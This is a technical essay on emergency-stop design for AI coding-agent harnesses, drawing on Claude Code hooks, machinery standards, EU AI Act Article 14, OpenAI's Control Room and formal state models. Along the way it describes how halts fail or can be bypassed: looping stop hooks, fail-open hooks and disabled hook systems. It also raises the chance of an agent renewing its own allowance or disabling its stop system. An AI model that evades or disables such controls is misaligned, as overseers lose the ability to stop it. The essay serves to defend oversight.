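Outcome names make scripts less portable. A test script that exits with code 2 works unchanged at Stop and TaskCompleted, but `keep_working` would be wrong at TaskCompleted, where a veto only keeps an entry open in the task list. The harness would have to reject names that don't fit the event, and it should do so when the programmer installs the hook, because at run time Claude Code normally lets the action go ahead if a hook's output is invalid. A misplaced `skip_action` could then let through the command it was meant to refuse.

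A name can also overstate what a signal does. Vetoing a stop guarantees only another model call, so `call_model_again` would be more accurate than `keep_working`, though less helpful to someone who doesn't know how the loop works.

A harness can rename a value without breaking existing scripts, which is the usual objection to renaming. Claude Code already does this for one of its permission modes. The interface labels the mode "Manual", but hooks still receive the older value, "default", so scripts that look for "default" continue to work. A harness could likewise accept "block" indefinitely when an agent tries to stop, and write "keep working" in the transcript. But users would have to learn both terms, and old examples would circulate for years.

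However, an old field name must keep its old effect. Claude Code accepts a field called `suppressOutput` but does nothing with it. This is harmless for a display option but would be dangerous for a field meant to halt the agent.

Vetoing a stop is useful, and outcome names don't remove that feature. A developer who wants the tests to pass before the agent finishes can still ask for that, and `keep_working` describes the request better than "block" does.

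### One halt that outranks every other answer

A harness needs one signal that halts the whole run at any event and that no continuation, approval or retry can override. Better names don't help if another hook can overrule the halt or the event ignores it. In Claude Code, `"continue": false` takes precedence over other decisions, but more than half of the events ignore the field. If an event can't support a halt, the harness should refuse to install any hook that might return one there.

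The halt also shouldn't depend on the hook system alone. A user who turns off hooks with the setting `disableAllHooks`, perhaps to get past a faulty formatter, also turns off any emergency script that runs as a hook. In Claude Code, hooks an administrator installs through managed settings are exempt unless the administrator disables them there. But a programmer working alone may not have managed settings, so a key or command built into the harness is safer.

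A false alarm that halts the whole run does more damage than one that denies a single action, because it can end an overnight job in the first minute. If any add-on can send the halt, a badly written one can stop every session. A reasonable compromise is to let a person halt the agent unconditionally but restrict which hooks may do so.

### Showing the effect before and after

A person who is about to press a key should be able to read what it will do. Suppose the agent is editing auth.ts while a development server runs in the background, and the programmer has queued a message about the changelog. The harness could label the choices this way:

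- "Skip this edit. The agent keeps working."
- "End this turn. The agent then starts on your queued message."
- "End everything. This also stops one background command."

Claude Code's `/hooks` menu shows part of this information. It lists each installed hook with its source and the full text of what it runs, but the overseer still has to read the script and know the event's rules to learn the hook's effect.

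After the signal, the harness should check the processes themselves and report what has stopped, what is still running and what it couldn't confirm. In the FileChanged example, the screen showed "Halted by operator" because the script's author had written that message, but the agent kept running.

People stop reading labels that are always on screen, and the agent's state can change between reading a label and pressing the control. If a scheduled prompt comes due in between, "End this turn" may no longer leave the agent idle. The emergency control should therefore do the same thing in every state, so that its label never changes and people can use it without reading it first.

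### Limits on time and spending

Any tool call, even listing a folder, resets Claude Code's count of continuations. Limits on total time and total spending don't have this weakness, because tool calls don't reduce either total.

The release.sig loop ran for eight hours and cost $72, at 20 seconds and $0.05 per model call. If the programmer had also set limits of 30 minutes and $5, the time limit would have ended the run after 90 calls, at a cost of $4.50.

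These limits can also cut off useful work. At two calls per round, a repair that needs 30 rounds takes 20 minutes and fits within the limit. One that needs 60 rounds takes 40 minutes, and the harness would end it after round 45. The programmer has to guess the size of the job in advance, which is hard for jobs people leave running overnight. A warning at 80% of the limit would let anyone watching extend it.

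For the limits to work, the harness has to end the run directly when the agent reaches one. If it asked the model to finish instead, that would lead to a Stop event, which the hook could veto. Only a person should be able to renew the allowance. If every new turn brought another 30 minutes, an agent with a scheduled prompt could renew its own allowance all night.

### What machinery standards require of an emergency stop

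Makers of industrial machines have dealt with similar problems for decades. The third edition of ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, sets requirements for most machines, except hand-held ones and those that an emergency stop wouldn't make safer.

Under the standard, a single human action triggers the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. The machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may affect the stopped operations before then.

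ISO also requires a design in which deciding to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a press shouldn't have to worry about damaging the workpiece. Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives, adds in its guidance *stop and emergency stop function* that the user must understand instantly how to operate the device, without consulting instructions. By contrast, the stop command for Summer Yue's agent worked only if the message matched a phrase on a list.

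Resetting the button must not restart the machine, because the person who resets it may not know whether the machine is safe to start. Someone may have reached in to clear a jam after it stopped, or the fault that caused the emergency may still be there. Requiring a separate start command gives people time to check before the motor runs.

Claude Code's Escape key lacks this protection, because queued messages restart the agent. An emergency halt for an agent would hold queued messages, scheduled prompts and wake-ups. After the reset, the agent would stay idle, and the programmer would choose which of them to release from a list on the screen. The drawback is that someone who halts an agent on Friday evening will find on Monday that none of its scheduled checks ran.

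Under the standard, a stop also mustn't impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing a fire, and some equipment may need to stay on. One of the standard's examples is the magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place. If the chuck lost power while the piece was still spinning, the piece could fly off. During a database migration, the equivalent might be the maintenance page that keeps customers from placing orders. A halt that killed every process, including the one serving that page, would let customers place orders in a half-converted database.

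Large installations have several emergency stops, each covering one section. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalog summary of ISO 13850, explains that these sections may overlap, but people must be able to tell at each button which section it covers. An agent with subagents and background commands likewise needs information next to its stop control about what the control stops.

Finally, under the standard, manufacturers may not use an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. A person can press a stop button only after noticing a problem, so an agent that shouldn't delete production data still needs an account without permission to delete it.

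### Three ways to stop a machine or an agent

ISO 13850 relies on another standard, IEC 60204-1, for the electrical details. IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which differ in when, or whether, the machine loses power. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as removing power immediately for an uncontrolled stop. In category 1, the machine keeps its power while it brakes and loses it once it has stopped. In category 2, the machine makes a controlled stop and keeps its power afterward.

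Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies the categories to a robot arm. In a category 2 stop, the arm halts without leaving its planned path, and the drives stay powered. This makes it easy to resume, but a faulty command could also move the arm again. According to *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 may be used to shut down a machine in the event of danger, but category 2 may not.

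An agent needs access to act, just as a robot arm needs current to move. The agent can't do any more without a working process, a password or a network connection.

| Category | Machine | Agent | Suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the harness and everything it started, and revoke its access | An agent that is doing damage now | Work in progress may be left half done |
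| 1 | Brake, then cut the power | Finish the current batch or undo it, then revoke access | A migration with a safe stopping point nearby | The agent can still act during the delay |
| 2 | Brake and keep the power on | Pause and keep access | A change of plan or a question | Anything that wakes the agent can restart the work |

Pressing Escape in Claude Code is closest to a category 2 stop, because the session and its permissions remain. Anyone who presses it in an emergency is using a kind of stop that machine builders reserve for routine changes.

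Killing the harness is only part of a category 0 stop. A command that the agent started on another computer can keep running in its own process there, and a copied password still works. Revoking the agent's credentials at the database or email service blocks further requests made with them, but doesn't cancel requests the service has already accepted. To make revocation practical, the developer has to give the agent its own account, because revoking access to a programmer's account would also lock out the person who has to repair the damage.

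A category 1 stop needs a deadline. Otherwise an agent that never reaches a safe state never loses its access, and a model still pursuing the task could keep adding cleanup steps. The harness might allow 30 seconds for the current batch and then switch to category 0. It should also limit what the agent can do in that time, for example by letting the running command finish but refusing new tool calls. If reaching a safe state requires a new action, such as undoing the batch, the developer can write a fixed script for the harness to run.

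### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require a comparable control for high-risk AI systems, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, the people who oversee such a system must be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

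The first power applies to a result, while the stop button applies to the system's operation. For example, a recruiter can override a system's rejection of a job application while the system continues with the next applicant. The distinction is less clear for an agent, because its outputs include actions. The overseer often has no way to reverse an email that the agent has already sent.

Article 14 requires a system to halt in a safe state, so killing its process doesn't always comply. The wording seems closest to category 1, though Article 14 doesn't name a category or define "safe state". What counts as safe depends on the system. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of a smart insulin pump. A pump that has calculated a dangerous dose must not deliver it, but a patient who gets no insulin for many hours is also in danger, so a safe halt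 might mean returning to a fixed dose set by a doctor.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is August 2, 2028, according to a timeline from SAIG. Technical detail was still missing when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, because the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was in development.

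A coding agent that repairs auth.ts is probably not in the high-risk category. The same harness could be high-risk if a company used it to rank job applicants, and the company would then have to know whether the stop button leaves background work running.

### OpenAI's central halt

Some developers have moved the stop mechanism out of the individual harness. In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system that tracks model workloads across its research infrastructure, including agents that run during training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

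The 35 seconds begin with the decision to act. If a monitoring system and a person take three minutes to notice a problem and agree to act, the model can keep producing output for up to 3 minutes and 35 seconds. Once the output ends, the model can't request another tool call, but a command already running may need a separate stop. A command that deletes 50 records a second could remove 1,750 in the last 35 seconds.

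OpenAI designed Control Room to survive failures elsewhere in its infrastructure. Unlike most hooks, it fails closed, so the models' output stops if Control Room itself breaks. An outage in Control Room can therefore interrupt research jobs that had nothing wrong with them. This is a sensible tradeoff for a company worried about models that act against its wishes, because otherwise a model could escape control by disabling the system that stops it.

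### A harness with four states

Besides publishing a time limit, a developer can check a design before building it. Degani's method of drawing a machine as states and arrows works for this if we reduce the harness to four states. The harness is *thinking* while the model produces output, *acting* while a tool runs, *ending* when the model has tried to finish, and *halted* when no more work will happen without a new instruction.

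| From | To | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Acting | The model requests a tool call, and the overseer allows it |
| Thinking | Thinking | The overseer denies the call, and the model gets an error |
| Thinking | Ending | The output contains no tool call |
| Acting | Thinking | The tool returns a result |
| Ending | Halted | No hook vetoes the stop |
| Ending | Thinking | A stop hook vetoes the stop |

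Each move along an arrow is one step. The requirement for a halt signal has two parts:

If the stop signal arrives at step *n*, the harness halts by step *n* + *k* and starts no new tool call in between.

Here *k* is a number the developer chooses in advance. Requiring only that the agent eventually halts would be too weak, because no amount of waiting could show that a design fails the requirement.

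A stop hook that always blocks removes the arrow from ending to halted, the only arrow into the halted state, so the harness can never halt, whatever the model does. If the model responds with text alone, the harness alternates between thinking and ending forever. The requirement fails for every value of *k*.

The HALT script that vetoed both tool calls and stops also removes the arrow from thinking to acting. No new tool call can start, so the second part of the requirement holds. The first part still fails because the loop between thinking and ending remains.

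To repair the design, add a halt flag that outranks everything else. While the flag is set, the harness ignores the arrows above and uses these:

| State when the flag is set | What the harness does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Discards the unfinished output | Halted |
| Acting | Stops the tool, or lets it reach a safe point before a deadline | Halted |
| Ending | Ignores any veto from a stop hook | Halted |
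| Halted | Waits for a reset | Halted |

The harness now halts in one step from any state, and no arrow leads to acting. The requirement holds with *k* = 1, even if the stop hook still blocks every time.

The halt has to bypass the ending state. If a developer implemented it by telling the agent to finish, so that the usual cleanup runs, the harness would move from thinking to ending, where the stop hook could veto the stop and bring back the endless loop.

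Steps have no fixed length, so the design also needs a time limit. Suppose the harness checks the flag once a second, gives a running tool 30 seconds to reach a safe point and needs up to five more to kill it. The longest wait is then 36 seconds.

The flag must also stay set until a person resets it. The reset clears the flag but leaves the harness halted until a separate start instruction moves it to the thinking state. If a queued message could move the harness to that state while the flag was set, the design would break the ISO 13850 rule that no start command may take effect until the stop is reset.

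This small model leaves out work beyond the loop, such as background commands. The developer can add a yes-or-no variable for whether any such work is running. The four states, the flag and this variable give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, still few enough to check by hand. "Halted, with a background command running" should count as a failure. This happens, for example, when a user interrupts a session with Escape and a development server keeps running.

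### The theory behind the check

In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control, a general theory of such controllers. Their supervisor watches a system and can disable some events but not others. In an agent harness, the overseer can prevent a tool call but can't prevent a running tool from crashing.

In this theory, a supervised system is "nonblocking" if it can still reach completion from every state it can enter. The term means nearly the opposite of "block" in a hook. A stop hook that always returns "block" makes completion unreachable, so the system isn't nonblocking. The release.sig hook has the same fault if the file can never exist.

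Nonblocking is a weaker requirement than the one for the halt signal. A hook that waits for passing tests meets the nonblocking requirement as long as the agent could still make them pass, even if it never does. The theory also helps explain which vetoes end a run. In the theory's basic form, the supervisor can only disable events, so it can stop an agent only by disabling an event the loop needs to continue. Claude Code's PostToolBatch veto does this by preventing the next model call.

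In computer security, Fred Schneider described security automata in 2000. These monitors check each action before a program takes it and end the program if the action would break a rule. Ending the program is the monitor's only response, so an inverted veto is impossible. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if a violation becomes visible at some definite point. It can enforce "no tool call after a halt signal" and "halted within *k* steps", but not "the agent eventually finishes its task".

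Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later described edit automata, which can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. A denial works like suppression. A stop hook both suppresses the end of the turn and inserts a new instruction. These powers let an overseer correct an agent without ending its run, but the overseer has to know which effect a signal will have.

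Larger designs have too many combinations to check by hand. A model checker is a program that explores every state a design can reach and prints any sequence of steps it finds that breaks a requirement. For the design that resets its count of continuations at every tool call, it would print the loop in which the agent resets the count by listing a folder before each attempt to stop.

Researchers have also used formal models to look for mode confusion. Nancy Leveson and colleagues listed design features that tend to cause it, such as inconsistent behavior and mode changes that nobody commanded, and searched specifications for them. John Rushby modeled both the machine and the operator's beliefs about it, then used a model checker to search for sequences of events after which the beliefs no longer matched the machine's state. He demonstrated the method on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner,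 where one pilot input could cancel a planned level-off at a chosen altitude.

For Claude Code, the model of the operator's beliefs could contain the single rule that exit code 2 makes the agent do less. The checker would find a disagreement as soon as the agent tried to finish, because the operator would expect a halt but the agent would go back to thinking. However, the result depends on how accurate the model of the harness is, and a developer who writes that model from the documentation won't discover where the product differs from the documentation.

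### Tests for a deployed harness

Only a test on the real product can reveal such departures. The basic plan is to send each signal at each event, with the hook first working, then crashed, then timed out, and record what is still running each time. Testing three signals (allow, veto and halt) at all 33 of Claude Code's events would take 297 runs, but a team that uses hooks at only three events needs 27.

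It may seem pointless to test a signal from a crashed hook, but a hook can print its answer and then fail. Suppose an emergency script at PreToolUse prints `"continue": false` and then tries to notify a manager over the network. From Anthropic's rules, one would expect these results:

| What the script does after printing the halt | Default setting | With `"onFailure": "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 0 | The run ends | The run ends |
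| Exits with code 1 | The run ends | The harness blocks the call, but the run probably continues |
| Hangs until the time limit | The call goes on to the permission checks | The harness blocks the call, but the run probably continues |

In the second row, the harness treats the whole hook run as a failure, so a setting meant to make the hook safer would weaken a halt to a denial. In the third row, the harness discards the halt along with the rest of the output. The script should print its answer and exit, and leave the notification to a separate process whose output it has redirected.

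A team can run the tests in a disposable copy of a project:

1. **Start activity that leaves a trace.** Have the agent run a command that writes the time to a file once a second. Start another in the background and a third from a subagent. Queue a message and schedule a prompt. The last time in each file will show when that activity really ended.

2. **Confirm that the hook runs.** Find it in the `/hooks` menu, then ask for a harmless command that it should refuse.

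3. **Send each signal with the hook working.** Include a stop hook that always blocks, and check that the halt still ends the run. Send the human signals too: Escape, a typed "stop" and a refusal at a permission prompt.

4. **Break the hook.** To test `"onFailure": "block"`, Anthropic suggests leaving the script missing and asking the agent to run `ls`. The harness should refuse the command, and the error should mention the setting. Then make the script exit with code 1, both before and after it prints an answer.

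5. **Make the hook too slow.** Give it a time limit of a few seconds and have it sleep for longer. Also try a script that starts a background process and exits before that process prints "deny". Claude Code has stopped reading by then, so the refusal comes too late.

6. **Test web services separately.** If a policy server answers with the status "403 Forbidden", Claude Code counts this as an error and by default lets the action go ahead. To refuse, the server has to report success and put the denial in the body of its response.

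7. **Reset the halt and wait.** The agent should stay idle until somebody gives it a separate instruction to start, even after the scheduled prompt comes due.

For each run, the tester should record whether the action happened, whether the harness called the model again, and which commands, subagents, queued messages and scheduled prompts remain. The tester should also record the on-screen message and compare it with the files. If the screen shows "Halted" while a file is still gaining a line every second, the test has failed. The team should repeat the tests after every update, because a new version can reverse what a signal does, as happened with Azure's stop hooks in 2026.
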